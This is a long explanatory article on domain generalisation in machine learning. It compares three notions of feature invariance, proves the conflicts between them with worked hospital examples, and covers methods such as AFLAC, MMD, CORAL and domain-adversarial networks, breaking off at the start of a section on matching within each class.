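# Separating invariant from domain-specific features for domain generalisation

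## What do "predictive", "invariant" and "domain-specific" mean?

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, cameras or years, so that it predicts well on a new source that contributed no training data. Models trained in the ordinary way often do badly at this because they rely on features that are useful only in the training sources. One family of methods tries to separate the features a model extracts from its input into two parts. One part holds features that are informative about the outcome and do not depend on the source, and the model predicts only from these. The other part holds whatever varies with the source. However, "do not depend on the source" has at least three precise meanings, and a feature can fully satisfy one of them while failing the other two.

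### When a model learns the hospital

In a well-known study of chest X-rays, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on images from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and tested them on images from a third, a patient-care network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital alone was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Ranking the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is guessing.) A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai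 X-rays. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture revealed the hospital, as did most other regions of the image.

To find out whether the pneumonia detectors used this, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. When nearly all the cases were at Mount Sinai (9.9% of patients there, 0.1% at NIH), the model scored 0.899 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, it scored 0.739 and 0.732. So the first model did much better at the training hospitals, but its performance dropped sharply in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise, since that dataset held only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals around 0.641 and 0.732 overlap, but the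 fall from 0.899 to 0.641 is far too large for this imprecision to explain.

The problem has persisted beyond the networks of 2018. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, tested models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, across one Swiss and two American intensive-care datasets. A network trained on one of the American datasets scored an AUC of 0.676 on Swiss patients, while the same type of network trained on Swiss patients scored 0.748.

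### Domains, encoders and ordinary training

A domain (D), sometimes called an environment, is a source of data with its own distribution. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a joint probability distribution over inputs X and outcomes Y. Under this definition, two hospitals are different domains if they differ in their patients, how common the disease is, or how it appears on a scan.

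Most of the models in question work in two stages. An encoder turns the input, say an image or a patient's record, into a list of numbers, the representation Z, and a classifier computes a prediction of the outcome from Z. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, write the whole predictor as f = w∘φ, with φ for the encoder and w for the classifier. The ordinary way to train both is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the predictor with the smallest average loss on the training examples,

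(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is a penalty that grows with the error on a single example. Nothing in the formula refers to domains. If a metal token in the corner of an X-ray lowers the average loss, a model trained by ERM will tend to use the token.

Domain adaptation is easier than domain generalisation because the developers already have data from the new domain during training, usually without labels. For example, a hospital might give them a year of undiagnosed scans before it receives the model. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two tasks by their goals. Adaptation aims for low error on one particular domain, while generalisation aims for low expected error on a new domain drawn at random. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that without data from the new domain, a method has to assume that something stays the same between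 the training domains and the new one. Methods differ mostly in what they assume stays the same.

### Three ways for domains to differ

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y factors as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), and the standard names for distribution shifts indicate which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Hospitals see different patients, but a patient with a given record has the same risk at any of them. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 design for a bedside warning system, gives the example of a specialist heart centre whose patients arrive with higher levels of a blood marker of heart strain than patients at a general hospital. Shifts in the inputs are large in practice. When Tranchellini and colleagues compared 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and urine output, between the Swiss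 dataset and each of the American ones, 16 to 18 differed by a medium or large amount. Between the two American datasets, seven did.

Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. For example, a disease may be more common at one hospital than another but look the same on scans from both.

Under posterior drift, P(Y|X) changes, and the best classifier changes with it. Others call this concept shift or concept drift. Zhu and colleagues take their main examples from language, where two readers may disagree on whether the same sentence is offensive. In medicine, treatment can cause this drift. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a site that intervenes earlier, so fewer patients deteriorate from the same physiological state.

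Label shift also changes P(Y|X), by Bayes' rule, since a suspicious scan is more likely to indicate disease where the disease is common. Posterior drift differs in that the best answer for a given input changes, and sometimes reverses. Real cases also mix these types of shift. Duan and colleagues describe an American online retailer that trained a model to predict which customers would stop buying. The retailer trained it on customers from before its first "buy one, get two free" campaign, then applied it to customers who joined after. The new customers were a visibly different group, which is covariate shift. The link between large emailed discounts and customer behaviour also reversed, from customers leaving before the campaign to customers staying afterwards. The model's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.676.

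### Three meanings of "invariant"

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare*, state the principle behind the two-part split, which is that invariant features should be "both predictive of the outcome and insensitive to domain information". Their method splits a patient's representation into an invariant part and a "covariate" part. It is a domain adaptation method and assumes covariate shift only, but the principle is common to the whole field.

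Both demands are necessary. An encoder that outputs the same number for every patient is perfectly insensitive to the hospital and perfectly useless, a degenerate case that Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, rule out by asking for the most predictive representation among the invariant ones. "Predictive" is the easy half of the principle. A feature is predictive if knowing it improves a guess at the outcome. "Insensitive" is where the meanings multiply, and Wang and Veitch set them out as statements of statistical independence. (The symbol ⊥ stands for "is independent of", and a vertical bar for "given".)

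Marginal invariance, written Z ⊥ D, means that the features have the same distribution in every domain. Someone who saw only a patient's features could then guess the hospital no better than by always naming the largest one. A domain probe, which is a classifier trained to predict the domain from the representation, tests for this, and representations learned in the ordinary way tend to fail badly. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) probed ten large models that turn images of stained tissue into features. A simple probe on one model's features identified the medical centre correctly for 99.3% of images, and the same kind of probe identified the cancer type correctly for 83%.

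A diagnostic classifier may not use the centre signal in its features, even when a probe can detect it. To test whether it does, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, trained classifiers on six such models. They progressively strengthened the link between diagnosis and centre in the training slides, then tested on slides where the two were unrelated. In most configurations, accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, although two of the models lost little accuracy on breast cancer. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training made every model tested more robust to differences between centres, with little loss in how well its features separated the classes.

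Class-conditional invariance (Z ⊥ D | Y) means that, within each class, the features have the same distribution in every domain. For example, the features of ill patients have the same distribution in every hospital, and so do those of healthy patients. The overall distribution of Z may still differ between hospitals if one has a higher proportion of ill patients. "Domain-insensitive" usually means either marginal or class-conditional invariance, and papers often do not specify which.

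Predictive invariance, written Y ⊥ D | Z, means that given the features Z, the outcome Y has the same distribution in every domain D. For example, once a doctor knows a patient's Z, knowing which hospital the patient is in doesn't help predict the outcome. *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (2025) uses a version of this for health records, assuming that some subset of the recorded features relates to the outcome in the same way everywhere, while many others have effects specific to the institution that recorded them. A feature whose relation to the outcome changes between domains is called spurious.

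A predictively invariant feature is not necessarily predictive, because its relation to the outcome can be stable across domains but weak. Under the covariate shift assumption, P(Y|X) is the same in every domain, so the entire input is predictively invariant, including scanner marks, even though it may be far from marginally invariant.

### Two hospitals, three features

Suppose that 20% of patients in hospital A have a disease and 50% of those in hospital B, and take 1,000 patients from each.

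The first available feature is a laboratory test that detects 90% of ill patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones in both hospitals, so it is class-conditionally invariant by construction. In A, it flags 180 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so a patient who tests positive has a 180/260, or 69%, chance of being ill. In B, it flags 450 of the 500 ill patients and 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so the chance is 450/500, or 90%.

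A genetic marker would be predictively invariant if its carriers had an 80% risk of the disease in both hospitals and everyone else had a 10% risk. For the overall disease rates to be 20% in A and 50% in B, though, 14% of patients would have to carry the marker in A and 57% in B, so knowing whether a patient carries it helps considerably in predicting which hospital they are in.

Finally, suppose half the patients in each hospital have a certain blood marker. The marker is marginally invariant, so a domain probe given only this marker could not tell the hospitals apart. But the marker is associated with higher risk in A (30% with it, 10% without) and lower risk in B (20% with it, 80% without).

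| | Laboratory test (A / B) | Genetic marker (A / B) | Blood marker (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients with the feature | 26% / 50% | 14% / 57% | **50% / 50%** |
| Share of ill patients with it | **90% / 90%** | 57% / 91% | 75% / 20% |
| Share of healthy patients with it | **10% / 10%** | 4% / 23% | 44% / 80% |
| Risk with it | 69% / 90% | **80% / 80%** | 30% / 20% |
| Risk without it | 3% / 10% | **10% / 10%** | 10% / 80% |

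Each feature meets exactly one of the three conditions, because the conditions conflict whenever the feature is informative and the disease is more common in one hospital than in the other.

These differences matter when a third hospital opens. If the genetic marker's pattern holds there too, its 80% and 10% figures still apply. To interpret a positive laboratory test, we also need to apply Bayes' rule with the local prevalence. The blood marker's figures from A and B can't be used at the new hospital. A model trained by ERM on the pooled patients of A and B would estimate a 25% risk with the blood marker and 45% without it. It would therefore predict lower risk for patients with the marker everywhere, including in A, where the marker indicates higher risk.

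A real model gave results similar to those of the laboratory test. Zech and colleagues took a network trained at NIH and set its threshold in each hospital to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. It correctly cleared similar shares of patients without pneumonia, 25% at NIH and 21% at Mount Sinai. But a positive result was right 1.5% of the time at NIH and 40% of the time at Mount Sinai, mostly because pneumonia was much more common there.

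### What goes into the domain-specific part

The domain-specific part of a representation, which some papers call the covariate, covariant, private or style part, should hold the features that identify the domain and have no stable relationship with the outcome. In X-rays these include the metal token and traces of image processing, and in tissue slides they include the effects of the stain and the scanner. Wang and Veitch give the example of an eye-screening system that performed unevenly across 11 clinics in Thailand, possibly because of room lighting, worn cameras or inconsistent use of eye drops. Such features are harder to see in health records. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes a warning system that does well in its own hospital by relying on how often staff order tests and check on patients.

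Hu and colleagues use the invariant part to predict the outcome and the covariate, or domain-specific, part to predict the domain. Many methods discard the covariate part, but they keep it so that clinicians can inspect it and notice if it includes something medically meaningful about a subgroup of patients. This can happen because the separation is rarely clean. Information about the outcome can end up in the domain-specific part, and information about the domain can end up in the invariant part.

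Even a clean separation leaves some features hard to classify. The genetic marker is far more common in hospital B, but it also predicts risk most reliably in the example. Whether it counts as invariant depends on the definition, which varies between methods. Of the methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare, domain-adversarial networks (DANN), CORAL and MMD all encourage marginal invariance by matching the distribution of features, or some summary of it, across domains. C-DANN, a variant of DANN, matches the distributions within each class. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires a single classifier on top of the features to be the best one in every domain, which Wang and Veitch treat as a weaker form of predictive invariance. Given the three features one at a time, a method that strictly enforced marginal invariance would reject the laboratory test and the genetic marker, and keep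 the blood marker.

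## Can a feature be fully predictive and carry no domain information?

A feature that determines the outcome exactly also reveals something about the domain, unless the outcome is equally common in every domain. In the example of hospitals A and B, 20% of patients at A and 50% at B are ill, so an ill patient probably comes from B. With 1,000 patients from each hospital, 500 of the 700 ill patients come from B. If a representation held only the correct diagnosis, a domain probe could guess B for ill patients and A for healthy ones, and would identify the hospital correctly for 65% of patients, against 50% by chance.

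### Why any two kinds of invariance conflict

The conflict also affects features that predict imperfectly. Suppose that Z has both marginal and predictive invariance. The joint distribution of outcome and features in a domain is then

P(Y, Z | D) = P(Y | Z, D) · P(Z | D) = P(Y | Z) · P(Z).

For a label Y, feature Z and domain D, the joint distribution P(Y, Z | D) equals P(Y | Z, D) P(Z | D). Predictive invariance removes D from the first factor and marginal invariance removes it from the second, so the pair (Y, Z) is independent of D, and so is Y. If the disease is more common in one hospital than in another, no feature can have both properties, even if it predicts the disease only weakly.

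Class-conditional and predictive invariance conflict for a different reason. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with feature value z is ill are the overall odds of illness in that hospital, multiplied by how much more common z is among ill patients than healthy ones. Class-conditional invariance makes this multiplier the same in both hospitals. The overall odds of illness are 1 to 4 in A and 1 to 1 in B, so the odds for a patient with the same z are four times higher in B. For a positive laboratory test the multiplier is 9, which gives odds of 2.25 in A and 9 in B, or the 69% and 90% found earlier. The odds can match only if the multiplier is zero or infinite, which happens when z occurs in only one of the two classes. If this holds for every value, the feature determines the outcome exactly and both kinds of invariance hold.

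That leaves marginal and class-conditional invariance. Under class-conditional invariance, a feature occurs in the same share a of ill patients in both hospitals, and in the same share b of healthy patients. The share of all patients with the feature is then 0.2a + 0.8b in A and 0.5a + 0.5b in B. These differ by 0.3(a − b), so marginal invariance also holds only if a = b, in which case the feature carries no information about the disease.

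*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves all three conflicts for two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. The paper is about fairness, so its groups are people rather than domains, but the mathematics is the same. One of these conflicts became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, a failure of class-conditional invariance. The developer replied that a given score corresponded to the same risk of reoffending in both groups, which is predictive invariance. When groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfect score can have both kinds of invariance.

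Matsui Smola and Smola also show how the conflict eases when invariance is only approximate. For a yes-or-no feature, call the difference between its frequency in ill and healthy patients its signal. Then

signal ≤ (gap between hospitals overall + largest gap within a class) / (gap in prevalence).

The laboratory test has no gap within either class and an overall gap of 0.24 (26% of patients test positive in A and 50% in B), so its signal can be at most 0.24/0.3 = 0.8. Its actual signal, 90% minus 10%, equals this limit. Replacing a random half of the results with "negative" would make the test less informative about the hospital, but it would halve the signal along with the overall gap.

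### How many errors marginal invariance costs

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives the simplest lower bound on the error that invariance causes. If Z has the same distribution in both hospitals, any classifier that uses only Z flags the same share of patients, q, in each. In A, where 20% of patients are ill, the error rate is at least |q − 0.2|, because flagging too many or too few patients produces at least that many errors. In B, where 50% are ill, it is at least |q − 0.5|. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 0.3 for any q, so at least one of them is 0.15 or higher.

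This holds even if the original scans determine the diagnosis perfectly. The laboratory test errs on 10% of patients in each hospital, so its error rates sum to only 0.2. It can do better because it flags different shares of patients in A and B. If a method allows the flagged shares to differ by g, the same argument gives a minimum of 0.3 − g.

The bound treats the two hospitals equally, whatever their size. If B supplied only a few percent of the patients, a model could have a low average error while failing badly in B, as Zhao and Gordon point out.

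A better-known bound appears in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019). It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

error in A + error in B ≥ ½ · (d(Y) − d(Z))².

Here d(Y) is the distance between the outcome distributions of the two domains, and d(Z) is the distance between their feature distributions. The result requires a yes-or-no outcome that the input determines within each domain, predictions that depend on the input only through Z, and d(Y) at least as large as d(Z). For prevalences of 20% and 50%, d(Y) is 0.270. If the features are perfectly aligned, d(Z) is 0 and the two errors must sum to at least 0.037, about an eighth of the minimum from the simple argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily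 the tightest, and construct a case in which the errors sum to 1 while the bound is 0.

They also trained a domain-adversarial network (DANN) to recognise digits, adapting it between three image collections in which the digits have different frequencies. Accuracy on the new collection rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the training collection kept improving. We would expect this from the bound, but the collections also look different, so the digit frequencies may not be the only cause.

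All of these bounds apply to the domains whose features a method has aligned. In domain adaptation, the new hospital is one of these domains, so the bounds limit accuracy there directly. In domain generalisation, they limit accuracy only at the training hospitals. Accuracy will probably also be limited at a new hospital that resembles one of the training hospitals, but the theorems do not prove this.

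### How much invariance is free

In *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019) ask how much domain information a method can remove before its predictions get worse. They measure information with entropy. H(D) is the uncertainty about the domain D, in bits, and H(D|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the features Z are known, so a higher H(D|Z) means more invariance. The mutual information I(D;Y) = H(D) − H(D|Y) measures how much the outcome Y reveals about the domain.

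Their three theorems rest on one chain of inequalities:

H(D|Z) ≤ H(D, Y|Z) = H(D|Z, Y) + H(Y|Z) ≤ H(D|Y) + H(Y|Z).

Perfect marginal invariance means H(D|Z) = H(D). Perfect use of the input means H(Y|Z) = H(Y|X), so the features leave no more uncertainty about the outcome than the input does. Together, these conditions imply I(D;Y) ≤ H(Y|X). The first theorem covers the case without label noise, where H(Y|X) = 0 and any dependence between outcome and domain causes a trade-off. The second covers noisy labels, where a trade-off arises whenever I(D;Y) exceeds H(Y|X). By the third, the highest H(D|Z) possible without losing accuracy is H(D|Y) when there is no label noise, so the features need to reveal only as much about the domain as the outcome itself does.

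If hospitals A and B are equally large, H(D) is 1 bit, H(D|Y) is 0.927 bits and I(D;Y) is 0.073 bits. So a method can remove nearly all of the information about the hospital without losing any information about the label.

The conflict arises more often than the second theorem suggests. A noise level of 0.073 bits corresponds to about 0.9% of diagnoses being wrong at random, and most medical outcomes are much less predictable than that, so the theorem would rarely apply. But suppose the input also identifies the hospital, as chest X-rays did in the study by Zech and colleagues. Features that keep all the input's information about the diagnosis then have predictive invariance, because knowing the hospital adds nothing to the prediction. The derivation at the start of this section shows that they cannot also have marginal invariance if prevalence differs between hospitals. This situation is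 common, and it creates a trade-off at any level of noise.

### AFLAC: aiming for the free amount

The method that Akuzawa and colleagues propose, AFLAC, changes the target of adversarial training. DANN trains a discriminator to identify the domain from Z, and trains the encoder to make it fail. AFLAC keeps the discriminator but trains the encoder so that the discriminator's output matches p(d|y), the frequency of each domain among training examples with the same outcome. For an ill patient in our example, the discriminator should output 29% for A and 71% for B. For a healthy patient it should output 62% and 38%. These targets come from simple counting. The loss is

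γ · KL[p(d|y) ‖ q(d|z)] + classification loss,

where q is the discriminator's output, KL measures the mismatch between the two distributions and γ sets the weight of the first term.

A perfect match gives class-conditional invariance, but it is possible only when the features determine the outcome. Otherwise, an ill and a healthy patient can share the same features, while AFLAC requires different outputs for them. The match can then only be approximate, and the third theorem no longer describes the result.

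Akuzawa and colleagues tested AFLAC on domains that contributed no training data. In the rotated digits, each rotation angle is a domain, and the researchers made the digits 0 to 4 rarer at some angles. PACS contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. WISDM contains movement data from 36 people, some of whom avoided strenuous activities, and IEMOCAP contains emotional speech by ten actors. The ablation in the table is a version of AFLAC that matches p(d) and so aims for full marginal invariance.

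| Average accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | DANN | Ablation | AFLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, version 1 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 | **94.2** |
| Rotated digits, version 2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 94.0 | **94.5** |
| Rotated digits, version 3 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 91.6 | **92.9** |
| PACS | 67.4 | 67.2 | 67.2 | **68.0** |
| WISDM | 84.0 | 83.8 | 83.7 | **84.4** |
| IEMOCAP | 62.4 | 60.3 | 63.3 | **64.0** |

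AFLAC has the best average in every row, but on the real datasets it beats ordinary training by only 0.4 to 1.6 points. On WISDM the difference is about the size of the standard errors, and a method that matches features within each class also scored 84.4%. DANN's poor result on IEMOCAP comes entirely from one actor, for whom its accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 76.6% for ordinary training.

The results within each dataset support the theory better than the averages do. AFLAC beat the ablation for all four IEMOCAP actors in the two sessions where the training data had the highest I(D;Y), and did worse than the ablation for both actors in the session with the lowest. On PACS, I(D;Y) was lowest when sketches were the new domain, where AFLAC scored 60.1% against 61.4% for ordinary training. DANN and the ablation sometimes beat AFLAC with the right γ, but their accuracy depended heavily on γ,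 which developers cannot tune on a domain they have never seen.

### The region of attainable accuracy and invariance

A representation can trade some invariance for accuracy. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) plots every possible representation as a point, with its information about the outcome, I(Y;Z), on the horizontal axis and its information about the domain, I(D;Z), on the vertical axis. The paper assumes that the input determines both the outcome and the domain. A constant representation is at the bottom left and the full input is at the top right. The ideal representation, at the bottom right, would keep all the information about the outcome and none about the domain, which is impossible if outcome and domain are related.

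Two points on the edge of the region show the terms of the trade. Keeping all information about the outcome requires at least I(D;Y) bits about the domain, or 0.073 bits for our two hospitals. Removing all information about the domain leaves at most

H(Y) − Δ · H(D)

bits about the outcome, where Δ is the gap in prevalence. For the hospitals this is 0.934 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.634 bits. So removing the last 0.073 bits about the hospital costs 0.3 bits about the disease, nearly a third of the total.

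We can see where the 0.3 comes from by building the best representation. Each of its values must be equally common in both hospitals. One value can cover 20% of patients in each hospital, all of them ill, and another can cover 50%, all healthy. The remaining 30% are healthy in A and ill in B but must share a value, so a classifier gets half of them wrong on average across the two hospitals. The average error is then 15%, the minimum under Zhao and Gordon's bound.

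The region is convex because an encoder can choose at random between two representations for each patient. Every point on the straight line between the two edge points is therefore attainable, and some representations may do better than the line. The amount of information lost also depends on the relative size of the domains. If B supplied 5% of the patients, H(D) would be only 0.286 bits and full invariance would lose 0.086 bits, because the errors could fall mostly on B. Zhao, Dan and colleagues derive a similar limit for numerical outcomes. If the outcome and the domain variable have correlation ρ, full invariance loses at least a share ρ² of the outcome's explainable variance.

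### Reweighting and generalised label shift

The conflict comes from unequal prevalence, so one response is to equalise it. If every ill patient in A counts four times, the weighted prevalence is 50% in both hospitals. The laboratory test then flags 50% of weighted patients in each hospital and is right about 90% of those it flags, so it meets all three definitions of invariance. The genetic marker no longer meets the one definition it met before, because its carriers' risk stays at 80% in B but rises to 94% in the weighted data from A. Reweighting therefore suits features with class-conditional invariance but can make a stable risk factor look unstable.

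The other reply is to require class-conditional invariance from the start. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, call this condition generalised label shift. Ordinary label shift requires the raw inputs to have the same distribution within each class across domains, which fails if two hospitals use different scanners. Generalised label shift requires this only of the learned features. A perfect classifier satisfies it whatever the prevalences, but violates marginal invariance when they differ. If the condition holds, the errors in the two domains sum to at most twice the highest per-class error rate in the training domain. For the laboratory test this limit is 0.2, which equals the sum of its errors.

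Matching features within each class in the new domain seems to require labels there, but Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead estimate the class frequencies from the model's own predictions. Suppose the laboratory test flags half the patients at a new hospital. If it still detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, the prevalence p must satisfy 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.5, so p is 50%. The method reweights the training classes to the estimated frequencies, then aligns the features.

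Adding this step to DANN improved accuracy on all 100 digit-recognition tasks with mismatched class frequencies, by 6.55% on average, and the gain grew with the mismatch. In another digit test, the researchers discarded 70% of the training examples from half the classes. DANN scored 83.2% unweighted, 84.5% with class weights only in its classification loss, and 94.4% with the true class weights in its alignment loss. This is strong evidence that the harm came from aligning domains with unequal class frequencies. The absolute scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report each method's best test accuracy at any point in training, and identifying that point requires labels from the new domain. The method needs unlabelled data from that domain, so it doesn't apply directly to domain generalisation.

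### When prevalence and features both shift

Work from 2026 addresses domains that differ both in class frequencies and in what each class looks like. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, bound the loss on a held-out domain by the sum of three terms:

- the loss on the training domains;
- for each class, the change in its frequency multiplied by the training loss on that class;
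- a constant multiplied by the average distance between a class's features in the training domains and in the held-out one.

The second term adds to the older results by showing that a change in prevalence does little harm if the model is accurate on every class, and none if it is perfect, which is the same exception as in the derivation above. For a laboratory test that moves from A to B, the term is 0.3 × 10% for each of the two classes, or 6 percentage points in total.

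Yeom and colleagues then propose a method, RC-Align, that pulls examples of the same class together across domains. To justify it, they bound the third term by the method's training loss plus other quantities, including the diameter of the feature space. No distance between features can exceed that diameter, so the bound guarantees nothing about the method. The evidence for RC-Align is therefore empirical. It averaged 73.0% on four standard benchmarks, against 68.9% for ordinary training.

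Their results on five datasets with very unequal class frequencies are more relevant to the conflict. DANN scored below ordinary training on four of the five. On TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs, it scored 68.7%, compared with 75.3% for ordinary training. C-DANN, which aligns features within each class, also scored below ordinary training on four datasets, so training for the right kind of invariance was not enough in practice. RC-Align reached 83.9% on the wildlife photographs, but a method that only rebalances the classes, without aligning domains, reached 81.6%.

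*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) studies a combination of label shift and covariate shift, in which the new distribution is the old one multiplied by two factors, one depending only on the input and the other only on the outcome. The paper extends earlier results from classes to numerical outcomes. It also restates the known result that unlabelled data from the new domain do not determine the two factors without further constraints.

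Suppose developers have labelled data only from A, and the laboratory test flags half the patients at a new hospital. Under pure label shift, the prevalence there is 50%, as calculated above. Under pure covariate shift, a positive result still means a 69% risk and a negative one a 3% risk, so the prevalence is 36%. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly but imply different risks for every patient. In domain generalisation, the developers don't even have unlabelled data from the new hospital, so they must use their knowledge of the hospitals to decide which kind of shift to expect.

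## How is domain information removed, and when does removal backfire?

Most methods for removing domain information trace back to a theorem about domain adaptation, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed in several papers between 2006 and 2010. The theorem limits how badly a classifier h can do in a new domain (the target) after training on a labelled one (the source):

target error of h ≤ source error of h + d + λ.

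Two classifiers may disagree with each other at different rates in the source and the target. The divergence d is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers of the type under consideration. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of this type can reach.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most d higher in the target than in the source, and in the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these errors gives the bound.

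Developers can measure the source error with labelled data and estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but they can't measure λ without target labels, so they usually assume it is small. The obvious strategy is then to train an encoder whose features keep the source error low and have the same distribution in both domains, which makes d zero. Zhao and colleagues describe the theorem as the foundation of many recent methods of this kind.

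A domain probe with error rate ε gives a rough estimate of the divergence, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 for a probe that does no better than a coin flip and 2 for a perfect one. For the network that correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of chest X-rays, the estimate would be above 1.996.

Domain generalisation methods have no data from the target domain, so they match the training domains to one another instead. *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of the bound to this case. It has one term for the largest divergence between training domains, which matching reduces, and another for the distance from the target domain to the nearest mixture of training domains, which nobody can measure in advance.

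### Matching means and covariances

An early method for domain generalisation comes from Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*. It uses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that scores how similar two examples are. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant points. The mean embedding μ of a domain is a function that gives, for any point, its average similarity to the examples in that domain. The squared distance between two mean embeddings is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

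‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² = average k within domain 1 + average k within domain 2 − 2 × average k between the domains.

With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For several domains, Muandet and colleagues average the squared distance of each μᵢ from the overall mean embedding. They seek a low-dimensional projection of the data that makes this average small while keeping the information that predicts the outcome. They assume that P(Y|X) is stable, or at least varies smoothly with P(X). Later methods add the squared MMD to a neural network's loss as a penalty with weight γ.

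CORAL is cheaper because it compares only the covariance matrices of the features, C₁ and C₂. Up to a constant, its penalty is

‖C₁ − C₂‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Equal covariances do not imply equal distributions. A yes-or-no feature that 20% of patients have in one hospital and 80% have in another has a variance of 0.16 in both, so this penalty would be zero even though the feature is a strong clue to the hospital. Some versions match the means as well, which would catch this case but not every difference.

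### Domain-adversarial training

DANN, the domain-adversarial network of Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, replaces the fixed distance with a classifier that learns to identify the domain. The network has an encoder with parameters φ, a label classifier with parameters w and a domain classifier with parameters v. If L_y is the loss on the outcome and L_d the loss on the domain, the objective is

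L_y(φ, w) − γ · L_d(φ, v).

The encoder and label classifier minimise this expression, while the domain classifier maximises it by making L_d as small as it can. A training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes features for a batch of examples from both domains.
2. The label classifier predicts the outcome for the labelled source examples, which gives L_y. The domain classifier predicts the domain of every example, which gives L_d.
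3. Both classifiers update their parameters in the ordinary way, so each gets better at its own task.
4. The gradient of L_d then travels back towards the encoder through a gradient reversal layer. This layer leaves the features unchanged on the way forward, but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back.
5. The encoder adds the reversed gradient to the gradient of L_y and updates its parameters.

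With η for the learning rate, the updates are

φ ← φ − η(∂L_y/∂φ − γ ∂L_d/∂φ),
w ← w − η ∂L_y/∂w,
v ← v − ηγ ∂L_d/∂v.

The minus sign inside the first bracket is the only difference from ordinary training. Without it, the encoder would learn features that make the domain easier to identify.

Suppose the encoder outputs a single number z, and the domain classifier computes the probability that a patient comes from hospital B as 1/(1 + e^(−2z)). For a patient from B with z = 0.5, this is 73%. Gradient reversal lowers z, whereas ordinary training on the domain loss would raise it. With η = 0.1 and γ = 1, one step applied directly to z lowers it to 0.446, and the probability falls to 71%. In the same step, the domain classifier's coefficient rises from 2 to about 2.01, which makes the classifier slightly better at recognising this patient's hospital. Ideally, training continues until even the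 best domain classifier can do no better than chance.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes an earlier version of the method, in which the reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −γ. Because γ affects only the encoder, the domain classifier learns at full speed even when γ is small.

Ganin and colleagues illustrate DANN with source data that form two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The target domain contains the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the source classes but misclassified part of the target. DANN, with the same architecture, classified every point in both domains correctly.

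### Matching within each class

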